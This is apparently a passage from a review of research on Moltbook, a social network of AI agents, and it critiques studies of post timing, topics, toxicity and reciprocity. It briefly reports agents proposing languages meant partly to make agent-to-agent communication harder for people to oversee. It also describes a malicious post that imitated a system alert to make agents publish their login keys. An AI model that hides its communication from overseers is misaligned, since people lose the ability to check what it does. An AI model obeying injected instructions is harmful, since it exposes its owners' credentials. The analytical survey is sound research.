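Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure such a difference from the timing of posts. The data covered 226,938 posts by 55,932 agents from the site's launch to 10 February. Li reasoned that an agent on a heartbeat wakes at set intervals and so posts at fairly even gaps, while a person who prompts an agent whenever they feel like it makes the gaps uneven. The measure of unevenness is the coefficient of variation (CoV):

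CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically are from their mean. Dividing it by the mean makes an agent that posts hourly comparable with one that posts daily.

Suppose an agent's gaps are 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours. The squared distances from the mean are 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.4. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.4, or 0.63 hours, so the CoV is 0.63 / 4, or about 0.16. Another agent's gaps are 0.2, 9, 0.5, 20 and 0.3 hours. The mean is 6 hours and the standard deviation is 7.76 hours, so the CoV is about 1.29.

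Li treated a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and one above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Li left out comments because agents may write them in reaction to something. Agents needed at least five posts to be classified, and 9,838 had that many.

| CoV | Agents | Share | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
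| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

By this measure, 15.3% of the classifiable agents were autonomous and 54.8% were human-influenced. These figures exclude the 82% of all agents that had posted too little to classify.

The percentages also depend heavily on how they are calculated. In a version dated five days earlier, Li required only three posts, used a shorter period, and found 26.5% below 0.5 and 36.8% above 1.0. Li attributes the change to the longer period and the exclusion of comments.

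### Irregular machines and regular humans

The method works only if agents post at regular intervals when no human prompts them, and they might not for several reasons. The table gives the CoV for some simple schedules without human prompts.

| Schedule | CoV | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| Checks the site every four hours and posts on a random half of its visits | 0.71 | Unclear |
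| Has ten gaps of four hours, then ten of 30 minutes | 0.78 | Unclear |
| Posts hourly from 8:00 to 23:00 and is off overnight | 1.29 | Human-influenced |

The second row matters most because a heartbeat only wakes the agent, and the model then decides whether to post. If it posts at random on a share p of its visits, the CoV over a long run is on average the square root of 1 − p, which is below 0.5 only when p is above 75%. An agent that skips more than a quarter of its visits will therefore usually fail Li's test for autonomy.

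The third row describes an agent that adopted Moltbook's change from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's data. The fourth could be an agent on a laptop that its owner shuts at night. It has the same CoV as the erratic agent in the worked example.

Real data show the same problem. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still running in March and found that 99 had irregular timing, with a CoV of 0.7 or more. Yet typical gaps were under four minutes, and the busiest account had taken 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds, too fast for a person to type. The researchers counted comments as well as posts, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Li's, but they show that a program's timing can easily be irregular. They don't show that a model was making decisions, since a simple script can also act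 in bursts.

It is just as easy to make the opposite error and count a person's scheduled posts as autonomous. An owner can write 50 advertisements and have a program post one every four hours, which gives a CoV of 0. Li acknowledges that people could mimic a heartbeat this way but thinks it would take sustained effort, although a scheduled script takes almost none. Li also found a group of 156 similar posts, 64% of them from "autonomous" accounts, about minting a crypto token called CLAW, which is the kind of repetitive job people write scripts for.

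The typical "autonomous" agent also posted 11.3 times a day. Li based the method on a four-hour cycle, which allows about six visits a day, so many of these agents were probably on some other schedule.

Li looked for support in two other signals. One was the content of the posts, such as promotional language or phrases suggesting a completed task, and the other was the type of X account that owned the agent, such as whether it had any followers. Neither was related to timing in the final version (p = 0.20 for content and 0.42 for ownership). Li interprets this as evidence that the signals measure different aspects of human involvement. That is possible, but in the earlier version both signals had risen with irregularity, and Li had cited their agreement as validation. The lack of agreement in the final version should therefore count at least a little against the method.

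Luo and colleagues also used timing, but to check that people posing as agents had not distorted their results. A test that combined four signs, including long inactive periods and little posting at night, flagged 8.8% of their 10,659 agents as likely human-run. A CoV above 1.0 flagged 20.1%. This is much lower than Li's 54.8%, but half of the agents in Luo's sample had posted no more than twice, and two posts have only one gap between them, so their timing can't be uneven. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many agents were human-run.

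### What the shutdown can show

Without the other signals, Li's main evidence comes from a shutdown. After the security breach, Moltbook went offline and reset every agent's key. Li treated the restart on 3 February as a natural experiment, an outside event that can reveal differences between groups by affecting them differently. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concluded that accounts with people behind them had come back first, which is what one would expect if irregular timing is a sign of human involvement.

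The comparison mistakenly uses 36.9%, the overall share from the earlier version, instead of the final version's 54.8%. The difference is still large after that correction, but the shutdown itself could have produced it. Any account that posted both before and after the shutdown has one very long gap in its record, and Li describes no step that removes it. For example, an agent that posts exactly every four hours might have nine normal gaps and one of 44 hours. Its mean gap would be 8 hours and the standard deviation 12 hours, giving a CoV of 1.5, so it would be classified as "human-influenced" only because the site was down.

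Most accounts that posted within six hours of the restart would have been active before it and so would have this gap. Many of the accounts in the overall figure joined later and would not have it. The early group would therefore look more irregular even if no humans had prompted their agents.

Another of Li's results fits this explanation. When Li measured timing within short windows, 47.9% of agents counted as autonomous from 3 to 6 February and 39.3% from 7 to 10 February, compared with 15.3% for the whole period. Neither window contains a gap from before the restart. Short windows can also make agents look more regular than they are, so the missing gap may not fully explain the higher percentages.

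Li also gives two incompatible accounts of the order in which accounts returned. In one, human-operated accounts came back first. In the other, which Li uses to explain the 47.9%, agents on heartbeats resumed before their owners re-engaged because they needed no manual set-up. But if the site had reset every key, every agent would have needed its owner's help to return, including those that then posted entirely on their own, so the order would show which owners were paying attention.

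Even the length of the shutdown is uncertain. Li puts it at 44 hours but gives start and end times that are about 68 hours apart. Elsewhere, Li dates the start to 1 February instead of 31 January, which would fit 44 hours. Other data suggest the site was working for at least part of this time. Luo and colleagues collected posts dated up to 2 February, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a burst of activity around 1 and 2 February. Li's own data include 101 comments from one group of accounts on 2 February.

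The order of return doesn't validate the classes. A better test would classify accounts using only their posts from before the shutdown, then compare how quickly each class returned. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, relying heavily on AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

### Tracing six viral themes

Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous. For each, Li searched for keywords, found the earliest matching post, and looked up the timing class of the account that wrote it. Li then compared how common the theme was before the breach and after the restart.

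| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in share of posts | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism, a lobster religion | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crypto promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Unclear | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
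| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li stresses that none of the six viral themes began with a clearly autonomous account. But only four of the accounts that started them could be classified, and just 15.3% of all classifiable agents were clearly autonomous. Even if timing had nothing to do with who starts a viral theme, there would be about a 51% chance (0.847⁴) that none of the four was clearly autonomous.

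The declines after the restart are also weak evidence. Li counted a theme as human-seeded if it fell more than twofold, reasoning that it had needed people to keep it going. But posts about "my human" fell 3.9-fold, a larger drop than in three of the four themes that Li attributes to people. Li attributes the "my human" posts to the site's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with, so themes can evidently fade for other reasons. Tens of thousands of new agents also began posting after the restart, which would shrink the share of any early theme they didn't take up.

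The same file suggested starting a discussion about "AI/agent life", so an agent that followed it could easily end up writing about consciousness without any prompting from its owner. The first post that matched Li's consciousness keywords, which included "awareness" and "existence", was about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI. It may have been unrelated to the posts that later went viral.

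There is more direct evidence for some individual cases. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, found that several viral screenshots either came from people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. Alexander found that the owner of Eudaemon_0, a prominent agent that alarmed people by campaigning for encrypted messages between agents, had made the messaging app it was recommending. These cases show, without relying on timing, that people staged or faked some of the most famous material. But they were picked because they were famous, so they are a poor guide to the other posts.

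It is disputed whether an agent founded Crustafarianism on its own. The agent's owner says it happened "while I slept". Alexander doubts this, though without conclusive evidence. Li thinks the announcement, with its absurd humour and its 63 remaining seats for prophets, reads like human writing, but language models can also write absurd announcements.

### What owners do

To find out how much owners control their agents, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 owners in July and August 2026 and surveyed 53 for *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*. Most said they supplied material and adjusted the set-up, but few said they directed individual posts. In the survey, 53% had given their agent material of their own and 45% had given it a persona. Nearly all had changed the set-up, and about two thirds did so at least weekly.

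One owner had his agent focus on the cost of food. When its replies became repetitive, he widened its subject to finance. Another gave his agent theology, slug biology and an invented religion to draw on, and was surprised by themes he had "never explicitly told it" about. A third used his agent for promotion and paid little attention to its posts as long as they earned karma and nobody took them for spam.

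These accounts describe something between staging and independence, where the owner chooses what goes into the agent and steps in when the results are dull, but the model writes the posts. The survey covered only owners of relatively distinctive agents, though, and fewer than one in five of those invited gave a usable response. People who typed posts themselves would have little reason to volunteer. Lai and colleagues couldn't check for this, because Moltbook doesn't record whether a human drafted or edited a post.

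To look for owners' influence, Luo and colleagues compared each agent's posts with its owner's posts on X across 43 features, including topics, moral language, mood and style. On 37 of them, agents resembled their own owners more than chance would predict, but the resemblance was slight. The strongest correlation was 0.174, which means that owners' ranks on that feature accounted for about 3% of the variation in agents' ranks. The true influence is probably larger, because the researchers had at most ten posts per owner.

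The resemblance persisted among agents with no public bio, which the researchers take as a sign that agents pick up their owners' habits through everyday use. Persona files could also explain it, because an agent without a public bio can still have a detailed persona file, and the researchers couldn't see those files. The resemblance remained when they excluded accounts that looked human-run, so people posing as agents probably don't explain all of it.

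A persona doesn't settle what an agent posts either. In *MoltNet*, agents' posts matched their declared personas only weakly.

Around 1 March, Moltbook rewrote the checklist that agents fetch at each visit, and the number of posts per day halved, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. This may be the best evidence that many posts came from agents on heartbeats, because people who wrote their own posts would have had no reason to read the checklist. Fading interest may have caused some of the drop. But if the new checklist caused most of it, many of the posts before March came from agents that were following the old one, and the site's operators influenced how much agents posted, in addition to anything their owners told them.

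### Staged, play-acted or real

Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called Moltbook "AI theater", and Li similarly described the famous posts as human performances staged through AI. This is true of some of the best-known cases, but it goes too far as a claim about the whole site, because it rests largely on a timing method that can't be used to distinguish a person from an agent that posts only when it has something to post.

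Simon Willison told the New York Times that the agents were replaying science fiction plots from the text they had learned from, and called their posts "complete slop". But he also considered the site evidence that agents had become much more powerful. The Economist similarly suggested that models have learned from a great deal of social media, so on a site that looks like Reddit they write what people write on Reddit.

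Willison's explanation is compatible with agents acting on their own, because a model trained on many stories about robots becoming conscious can write another without being asked. People arguing over Moltbook often confused where the words came from with who decided to post them.

Alexander proposed two tests that don't depend on whether agents mean what they write. The first is whether a post has real causes. If an agent complains that it hates working on a crypto site, the test is whether it really works on one and complains more when the project is going badly. The second is whether the post has real effects. If agents start a religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath, the test is whether they stop using tools that day, including in their work for their owners. An agent that passed both tests would be worth taking seriously even if one called its behaviour role-play.

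After the first weekend, he judged Moltbook "not too real yet" by these tests. One agent thanked another for a tip and wrote that it used to spend weeks debating software design, though no agent could then work on such a problem for weeks. Agents announced religions, studies and a strike, then mostly forgot about them. He found small exceptions, such as an agent that wrote a product review for another agent's one-dollar cryptocurrency bounty and apparently got paid.

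Alexander also looked for the prompts owners had used and found four people or agents willing to discuss them. Most of the prompts were variants of "go viral" or "post something provocative". If such prompts were typical, owners were asking their agents to get attention and the agents were choosing how. He would count that as moderately interesting behaviour by the agents, but he warned that four examples are very few and that owners who gave more specific orders might not admit it.

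He thought the agents failed to follow through mainly because they weren't capable enough, since the best models of the time could manage only tasks that take a person about four hours. He expected this to change quickly. By late 2026, agents in the AI Village had pursued individual goals for four months, so his verdict describes Moltbook's first days and may not hold for agents on the site now.

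The source of a post often doesn't matter for security. Researchers at 10a Labs point out that a malicious instruction is just as dangerous to the agents that read it whether a person or another agent wrote it. But researchers who want to study what models do when nobody is steering them need to know the source. They would need owners to share their persona files, their chat logs and the times when they stepped in. Lai and colleagues persuaded 11 owners to talk at length, and six of them passed questions on to their agents, so a small study of this kind should be possible.

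## What did the agents post about?

Most posts on Moltbook in its first two months were short commands for a program to read, nearly all of them for claiming crypto tokens. Ayan sorted 2.19 million posts from 61 days and found that 62.8% were commands and 37.2% were in natural language. The two kinds of post came from largely separate groups of agents. Among agents that posted, about 64% posted only token commands, 33% posted only natural language, and fewer than 4% did both.

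### Posts written for a program

A token command is usually the whole text of the post:

`{"p":"mbc-20","op":"mint","tick":"CLAW","amt":"100"}`

This command mints, or claims, 100 newly created units of a token called CLAW. It follows MBC-20, the protocol that sets the rules for writing these commands. Other commands create a new token, transfer tokens or link an agent's account to a crypto wallet.

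An indexer, a program outside Moltbook, reads these posts and records how many tokens each agent has. An agent with a linked wallet can then claim its tokens on a blockchain, where people can trade them. Outside developers adapted the system from BRC-20, a similar protocol for Bitcoin, without any involvement from Moltbook's operators. It spread quickly as owners set up their agents to take part.

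The protocol produces huge numbers of posts by design. *MBC-20*, the project's GitHub page by floflo777, gives the example of a token with a supply of 21 million and a limit of 100 per command, so claiming the full supply would take at least 210,000 posts. The developers also had a financial interest in popular tokens, because their team received 0.5% of each trade made through a trading pool.

Separating the two kinds of post changes the usual figures for the site considerably.

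| | All posts | Token commands | Natural language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 2,194,643 | 1,378,864 | 815,779 |
| Median length in characters | 107 | 78 | 630 |
| Received at least one comment | 28.0% | 8.2% | 61.3% |
| Comments per post | 5.13 | 1.33 | 11.54 |

Most natural-language posts on Moltbook received at least one comment. Across all posts, 72% received none, but that figure includes token commands, which gave agents no reason to comment. The average of 11.54 comments is a poor guide to a typical post because 3,504 very long threads contained more than half of all comments on the site.

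Most of the token commands came in one wave. On 9 February, the busiest day, they made up 96% of posts. ClawHub's *Moltbook Spam Filter*, an add-on that hides them, gives the same percentage and describes every forum as unusable. By March, agents were posting about as much natural language each day as token commands. Agents that posted both tended to move toward natural language over time, possibly because their owners changed their instructions once minting paid less.

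Ayan argues that earlier studies of Moltbook got odd results because they mixed the two kinds of post. This concern is reasonable for any study that includes posts from mid-February, but it doesn't fit the earliest data. Only 9% of posts from before 1 February were about economic subjects of any kind, so token commands can't have been the majority then.

### Three counts of the same conversation

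Ayan used software to convert each natural-language post into a list of 384 numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar lists. The software compressed these lists and divided the posts into 300 groups. A rough automatic step then assigned the groups to broad themes based on the groups' most distinctive words. The main themes stayed the same when Ayan used 200 or 400 groups instead.

For *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two researchers sorted a sample of 381 posts by hand into nine categories. They tested the model GPT-5.2 on the sample, where its labels matched theirs about 92% of the time, and then used it to label the whole set of about 44,000 posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covered only the titles of English posts. Software sorted the titles into 150 groups, which the researchers labelled by hand.

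| Subject | Jiang's data, to 31 January | Li and Ma's data, to 4 February | Ayan's data, to 29 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, software and tools | 11.8% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Crypto and finance | 9.0% | 18.0% | 10.6% |
| Consciousness and identity | 11.1% | 30.9% | 7.4% |
| Greetings and socialising | 32.4% | 15.7% | 3.4% |
| Moltbook itself | No such category | No such category | 8.7% |
| Mixed or other | 0.6% | None | 35.8% |

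The share of posts about consciousness and identity ranges from 7% to 31%, probably largely because the researchers defined their categories differently. Jiang and colleagues had a separate category for abstract opinions on philosophy, aesthetics and power, which contained 20.3% of posts. Adding it to their identity category gives 31.4%, almost the same share as Li and colleagues found when they put every post into one of six themes. Ayan left more than a third of posts in groups that mixed subjects such as food, sport and quantum physics. Agents may also have posted less about consciousness after the first week, but these studies can't show how much less.

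By all three counts, much of the conversation was more practical than the site's reputation suggests. One agent reported that Moltbook accepted its key for posts but rejected it for comments, and suggested a fix. Li and colleagues put 8% of posts in a security theme, in which agents warned one another about malicious skill files and prompt injection. In a post about Moltbook itself, one agent complained that agents were stuck in "Social Theater", writing low-value comments to collect karma.

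### Prophets, kings and manifestos

The most famous subject was Crustafarianism, a lobster religion. According to TokenPost, a crypto news site, it had a theology, a website, AI prophets and its own forum, lobsterchurch. The lobster was already a shared joke on Moltbook, where agents used lobster emojis and described their arrival as "hatching" or "molting".

Accounts posted repeatedly about the religion Crustafarianism. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) grouped posts from the site's first 12 days by subject and found more than 60 topics. One of the 16 most prominent had "sacred", "church" and "covenant" among its typical words, and the researchers identify it with Crustafarianism. This analysis can't show whether any agent followed the religion's rules.

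Other religious posts were advertisements. One invited agents to join the "Church of MEOWL" and promised that "holders" would be spared when Skynet, the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films, took over. An agent called KingMolt declared itself ruler, demanded upvotes as pledges of loyalty and promoted a token named after itself. Another agent used crypto chat slang to mock it for begging for followers. In *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, Cohney (2026) calls the religions and crypto promotion "digital theatre". The description fits KingMolt well, although its posts also had a commercial purpose.

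The manifestos against humanity got at least as much attention. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned them in the first week. A few days later, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026) covered the site under a headline about agents plotting to overthrow humans. But much of this material came from a single account, an agent called Hackerclaw. It wrote 4,535 nearly identical posts, typically seconds apart, with slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans". These posts made up about a tenth of the data that Jiang and colleagues collected.

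### How hostile were the posts?

Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 rate how harmful each post was.

| Level | Meaning | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | 73.0% |
| 1 | Edgy, such as boasting or mild provocation | 8.4% |
| 2 | Toxic, such as insults or hate speech | 10.4% |
| 3 | Manipulative, such as anti-human rhetoric or demands for obedience | 6.7% |
| 4 | Malicious, such as scams or attempts to obtain private data | 1.4% |

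The share of safe posts varied widely by subject. It was about 93% for technology, 50% for abstract opinions and 40% for politics. Economic posts were the most likely to be malicious, at 6.3%.

Levels 2 to 4 add up to 18.6% of posts, but Hackerclaw alone could account for more than half of these. If GPT-5.2 rated all of Hackerclaw's posts at level 2 or higher, the share for all other accounts was only about 9%. The ratings were also inconsistent. Anti-human rhetoric belongs at level 3, but only 2,977 posts in the dataset have that rating, so at least 1,500 of Hackerclaw's nearly identical posts must have received a different one.

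*No Agent's Land*, another study of harmful content on Moltbook, found toxic, manipulative or malicious material in 18.28% of posts. It documents campaigns that could produce thousands of posts in minutes, so a few accounts may have inflated this figure too. Ayan's search for racial and homophobic slurs found 105 matches in 815,735 natural-language posts, mostly in spam. A search for slurs misses most of what the other two studies counted, but the low count suggests ordinary hate speech was rare.

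The posts look milder in studies of mood, which rated most of them neutral. Brach and colleagues ran two classifiers, programs trained to recognise tone and emotion, on 232,000 posts. Two thirds were neutral, 19.5% positive and 13.9% negative. Curiosity was the main emotion in 10.4% of posts and anger in just 63 posts. Li and colleagues used different classifiers and found anger in 1.6% of posts, but also rated nearly two thirds as neutral.

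These results are consistent with the toxicity ratings, because a post can be harmful without sounding angry. One of the malicious posts imitated a routine system alert and told agents to publish their login keys. A mood classifier would probably rate much of that text as neutral.

Brach and colleagues suggest that the tone is mild because developers train models to avoid hostile language. This is plausible for most agents. If models wrote Hackerclaw's slogans and the insults aimed at KingMolt, a persona or an instruction can evidently override that training. But a person could also have posted the slogans with a simple script.

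The same researchers tested whether Moltbook's text would be harmful as training material. They trained a version of the open model Qwen2.5 on the posts, and with the strongest training its score on a truthfulness test fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on a similar amount of text from Reddit, a forum for humans, lowered the score almost as much, to 21.4%. With the lightest training, the Reddit version scored slightly worse than the Moltbook version.

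### Memory loss and "my human"

Many posts about identity were about memory. One agent wrote, "Every morning I wake up with no memories and check my own diary", which is a fairly accurate description of how OpenClaw's memory works. An agent called Minou, which said it was a few hours old, described reading about itself in configuration files and asked others whether the memory gaps were the strangest part of existing. Another had built a system to keep track of its tasks when a conversation grew too long for the model to take in at once.

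One of Scott Alexander's tests for taking an agent's post seriously was whether it had real causes. The posts about memory do better than the religious ones, because the gaps in agents' memory are real and affect what the agents can do. That doesn't show that an agent feels anything about the gaps. A model could describe them sadly because people write sadly about losing their memory.

Agents on Moltbook usually called their owners "my human". Some described useful work they did while their human slept. Others complained or asked for advice, as in a post reproduced in *Agents Unleashed*, "Can my human legally fire me for refusing unethical requests?" One agent asked for upvotes so it could find its human a girlfriend, and planned to pay for this with fees from a crypto token. Li and colleagues classified 5.4% of posts under a theme about helping people. More than half of these were positive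 in tone, about twice the share among all posts.

### Where the subjects came from

Willison's explanation, that agents replay stories from their training text, fits the style of many posts. Even without a forum, copies of Claude Opus 4 started writing about their own consciousness when Anthropic paired them in conversation. The subject came up much less often on Moltbook, so the agents' instructions and surroundings probably steered them toward other subjects most of the time. Details such as the daily diary come from OpenClaw rather than from training.

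Persona files can explain some of the wording. OpenClaw's default file includes the line "You're becoming someone." On Moltbook, an agent announced that it had just become "chii" and wrote, "I chose who to become." An agent with the default file could easily write this even if its owner had never mentioned identity. Custom files have a more obvious effect, since an owner who wanted an agent to found a religion could put the religion in the file.

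Moltbook's instructions suggested subjects to post about, which probably explains many of the more ordinary posts. Greetings were the largest category in the site's first days because many agents began by introducing themselves. The idea of greeting other agents didn't always come from the site. One newly "hatched" agent wrote that its human had first asked it to find out how the other agents were doing.

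There is less evidence that agents took their subjects from one another. They did read the posts they commented on. Ayan found a small but clear similarity in meaning between comments and the posts above them, averaging 0.182 compared with 0.117 for randomly matched pairs, on a scale where 1 means identical. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society* (2026) reports that agents adapted very little to those they interacted with. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), a study based on 100 days of posts, similarly attributes the distinct language of Moltbook's communities more to the agents they attract than to agents changing to fit in. However, *MoltNet* found that agents converged on the norms of their communities, so the question isn't settled.

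Agents sometimes said that another agent had changed their minds. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account called void_watcher, which posted about what to do with humans and said that three agents it had created had failed to settle the question. Another agent replied that uncertainty didn't stop it from doing its work well, and void_watcher said this made it reconsider its post. Only its later posts could show whether it had, since models often agree politely with whatever they have just read.

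Owners' financial motives explain the token commands and accounts like KingMolt better than any of these. An owner who wants free tokens or buyers for a token has a reason to make an agent post about tokens, whatever the model would otherwise write about.

### Proposals for new languages

Some agents proposed languages of their own. On 31 January, void_watcher announced "Moltspeak v0.1", which it said six agents had designed while arguing about whether it should exist. A Spanish-language forum introduced NEXAL, which required every line to be written so that a program could interpret it. Its stated purpose was to prevent misunderstandings between agents.

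In *Emergent Languages in Populations of Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Beltoft, Brach and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on *The Moltbook Files*, analysed more than 500 Moltbook posts that proposed new languages. They identified two motives. One was to save tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the other was to make communication between agents harder for people to oversee.

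The first motive makes sense, because owners often pay for a model by the token and a model can only take in a limited number of tokens at once. But a shorter-looking language doesn't necessarily use fewer tokens. A common English word is often a single token, while models usually have to split an unfamiliar string of characters into several. Each agent would also need the new vocabulary in its instructions or notes, and rereading it would use some of the tokens saved.

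Such proposals were rare. Five hundred posts would be about 0.06% of the natural-language posts in Ayan's data, though the two studies may not cover the same period. A proposal also doesn't show that at least two agents kept using the language.

Researchers can study that more easily in a laboratory. *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (Stengel-Eskin, Kirby and Sirin, Schmidt Sciences, 2026) presents early results from GlossoGen, a platform for studying how communication develops in populations of agents. Researchers using such a platform can record every message and check whether agents keep using a new expression and whether it helps with their task.

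## Did roles, relationships and norms form among the agents?

*Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) reports that within three to five days, agents on Moltbook were writing about their own governments, economies, tribes and religions. It also reports that agents rarely returned one another's attention, and that those who wrote most about consciousness interacted least. A language model can easily write about a tribe without one existing. Members of an actual tribe would come back to one another, do different jobs and follow shared rules, and this should show up in the record of who commented on whom.

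### Reciprocity, depth and heavy tails

Researchers usually treat a forum as a network, with a link from A to B if A has commented on something by B at least once. Reciprocity is the share of these links that run both ways, and researchers commonly calculate it in two ways.

Suppose that A and B have commented on each other. C, D and E have each commented on both A and B, and D and E have also commented on C, but nobody has returned any of these comments. That makes ten links, two of which have a return link, so reciprocity by links is 2/10, or 20%. The ten links connect nine pairs of agents, and only one pair is mutual, so reciprocity by pairs is 1/9, or 11%. In general, if r is the figure by links,

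reciprocity by pairs = r / (2 − r)

The figure by links is therefore never more than twice the figure by pairs.

The result also depends on which comments the data include. Suppose A wrote a post, B commented on it, and A replied to B's comment. If the data contain only comments made directly on posts, A's reply is missing, B's link to A looks unreturned, and both figures fall to zero.

Thread depth measures how far replies are nested. A comment on a post has depth 1, a reply to that comment has depth 2, and so on. A thread is flat if no comment in it gets a reply.

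Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, found that activity was heavy-tailed, meaning that most agents did very little and a few did far more. The number of agents with y posts and comments fell roughly in proportion to y^−1.7, so agents with 100 were about 50 times rarer than agents with ten.

### Why the figures range from 1% to 20%

Holtz found the highest reciprocity, 19.7%. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, found the lowest, 1.0%.

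| Study | Period (2026) | Active agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 6,159 | Reciprocity 19.7%; 93.5% of comments got no reply |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nine days | 27,269 | Reciprocity 4.1%; 88.8% of comments were shallow |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 15,083 | Reciprocity 1.0%, from comments made directly on posts |
| *MoltNet* | 27 January–28 February | 148,335 | Reciprocity 2.9% |
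| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 120,852 | Reciprocity 3.3%; 85.6% of threads with comments were flat |
| De Marzo, Marin and Garcia | 27 January–6 October | 184,909 | Median maximum depth of 3 in threads with 25 or more comments |

The choice of formula explains little of this range. Holtz and Price both counted by links, and the 3.3% from Zerhoudi and colleagues also matches a count by links. Counting by pairs would lower Holtz's figure to 10.9% and that of Zerhoudi and colleagues to 1.7%. Even if Zhang's 4.1% was counted by pairs, counting by links would raise it only to 7.9%.

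Missing comments probably matter more. The interface that Price and colleagues used returned only comments made directly on posts, and at most 100 per post, so their data lack post authors' replies to commenters. They also had only 20,040 posts up to 8 February, while *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society* had 290,251 up to the same date. An incomplete record lowers measured reciprocity even if the sample is random. For example, if researchers capture a random half of all links, they will have the return link for only half of the mutual links they capture, so measured reciprocity halves.

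In Holtz's data, about 7,500 comments received a reply, and 6,899 pairs of agents had responded to each other. Many of those pairs could therefore have come from agents answering comments on their own posts.

The site's growth probably lowered reciprocity as well. Zerhoudi and colleagues covered almost 20 times as many agents as Holtz, so any two agents were less likely to meet again. In the *Socialization* study's data, at least 53% of the agents that had posted also never commented, so they could not return comments on their posts.

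Reciprocity was therefore probably around 20% in the first days and lower afterwards, but these studies can't show how much lower.

### What matches human forums, and what doesn't

De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that the agents' activity resembles activity on human platforms in several ways. A few posts attract very long discussions, and a few forums get most of the posts. A post's discussion grows at a rate roughly inversely proportional to the post's age, as on Twitter. Holtz found that the average path between two agents was just under three links long, which is also typical of human networks. These patterns don't show that agents have relationships, because they also arise in networks that aren't social, as Holtz points out.

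Threads on Moltbook and Reddit differ more clearly. Reddit threads commonly reach a depth of ten or more when a conversation develops. On Moltbook, depth grows only with about the 0.1 power of the number of comments, so a thread with 100 times as many comments is about 1.6 times as deep. In a standard mathematical model of branching, the larger thread would be ten times as deep. When the number of comments doubles on Moltbook, upvotes rise about 1.7-fold, while on Reddit they roughly double.

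Agents seldom comment on their own posts. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the post's author commented in only 8.6% of threads that had comments, compared with 30 to 40% on Reddit. One likely reason is that the checklist agents fetched at each visit didn't include an instruction to look for replies to their posts until about 1 March. The share of threads in which the author commented didn't rise in the first four days of data after that change. De Marzo's data run seven months longer and show more nested replies. Only 13.2% of threads are flat. But that figure covers only threads with at least 25 comments, which have more chances to get a reply, so the new checklist may not have contributed to the difference.

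Comparisons of reciprocity with human platforms are less reliable. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with 22% on Twitter, but the Twitter figure is for accounts that follow each other, which takes much less effort than exchanging comments.

### Do token posts explain the oddities?

Ayan argues that shallow threads and low reciprocity are much less pronounced once the token commands are removed. Removing them does change how many posts appear to be ignored, since few agents comment on a token command. But other data suggest that it has much less effect on thread depth and reciprocity.

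Holtz's data ended nine days before the token wave peaked, and threads were already very shallow, with a mean comment depth of 1.07. Token commands also attract too few comments to have much effect on thread depth. Ayan's figures imply that they made up about 18% of posts with at least one comment. If they made up the same share in Zerhoudi's data and all their threads were flat, about 82% of the other threads would still be flat, compared with 85.6% of all threads.

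Reciprocity is harder to test because one busy commenter can create links to thousands of token accounts. But even if half of all links in Zerhoudi's data led to token posts and nobody returned any of them, removing those links would raise reciprocity only to about 6.5%.

### Hubs, authorities and mass commenters

The agents did behave differently from one another. In Price's data, 41% of accounts only posted, 32% only commented and 27% did both. The researchers also gave each agent a hub score, which is high if the agent comments on posts by many sought-after authors, and an authority score, which is high if strong hubs comment on its posts. No agent was in both the top 20 hubs and the top 20 authorities. Senator_Tommy, the leading authority, received comments from 288 agents and commented on posts by only 12. Eudaemon_0, the agent that had campaigned for encrypted messages, was more balanced.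 It received comments from 423 agents and commented on posts by 401.

Some of this specialisation may appear only because Price's data leaves out replies. FiverrClawOfficial received the second-highest number of comments of any agent in the *Socialization* study, which also counted replies. In Price's data it appears to receive none, because it wrote 2,480 comments and no posts.

In that study's data, nine accounts wrote about 40% of the 1.8 million comments posted up to 8 February. The busiest, EnronEnjoyer, wrote 166,624 comments and received 3,021. A much larger group of accounts posted only token commands.

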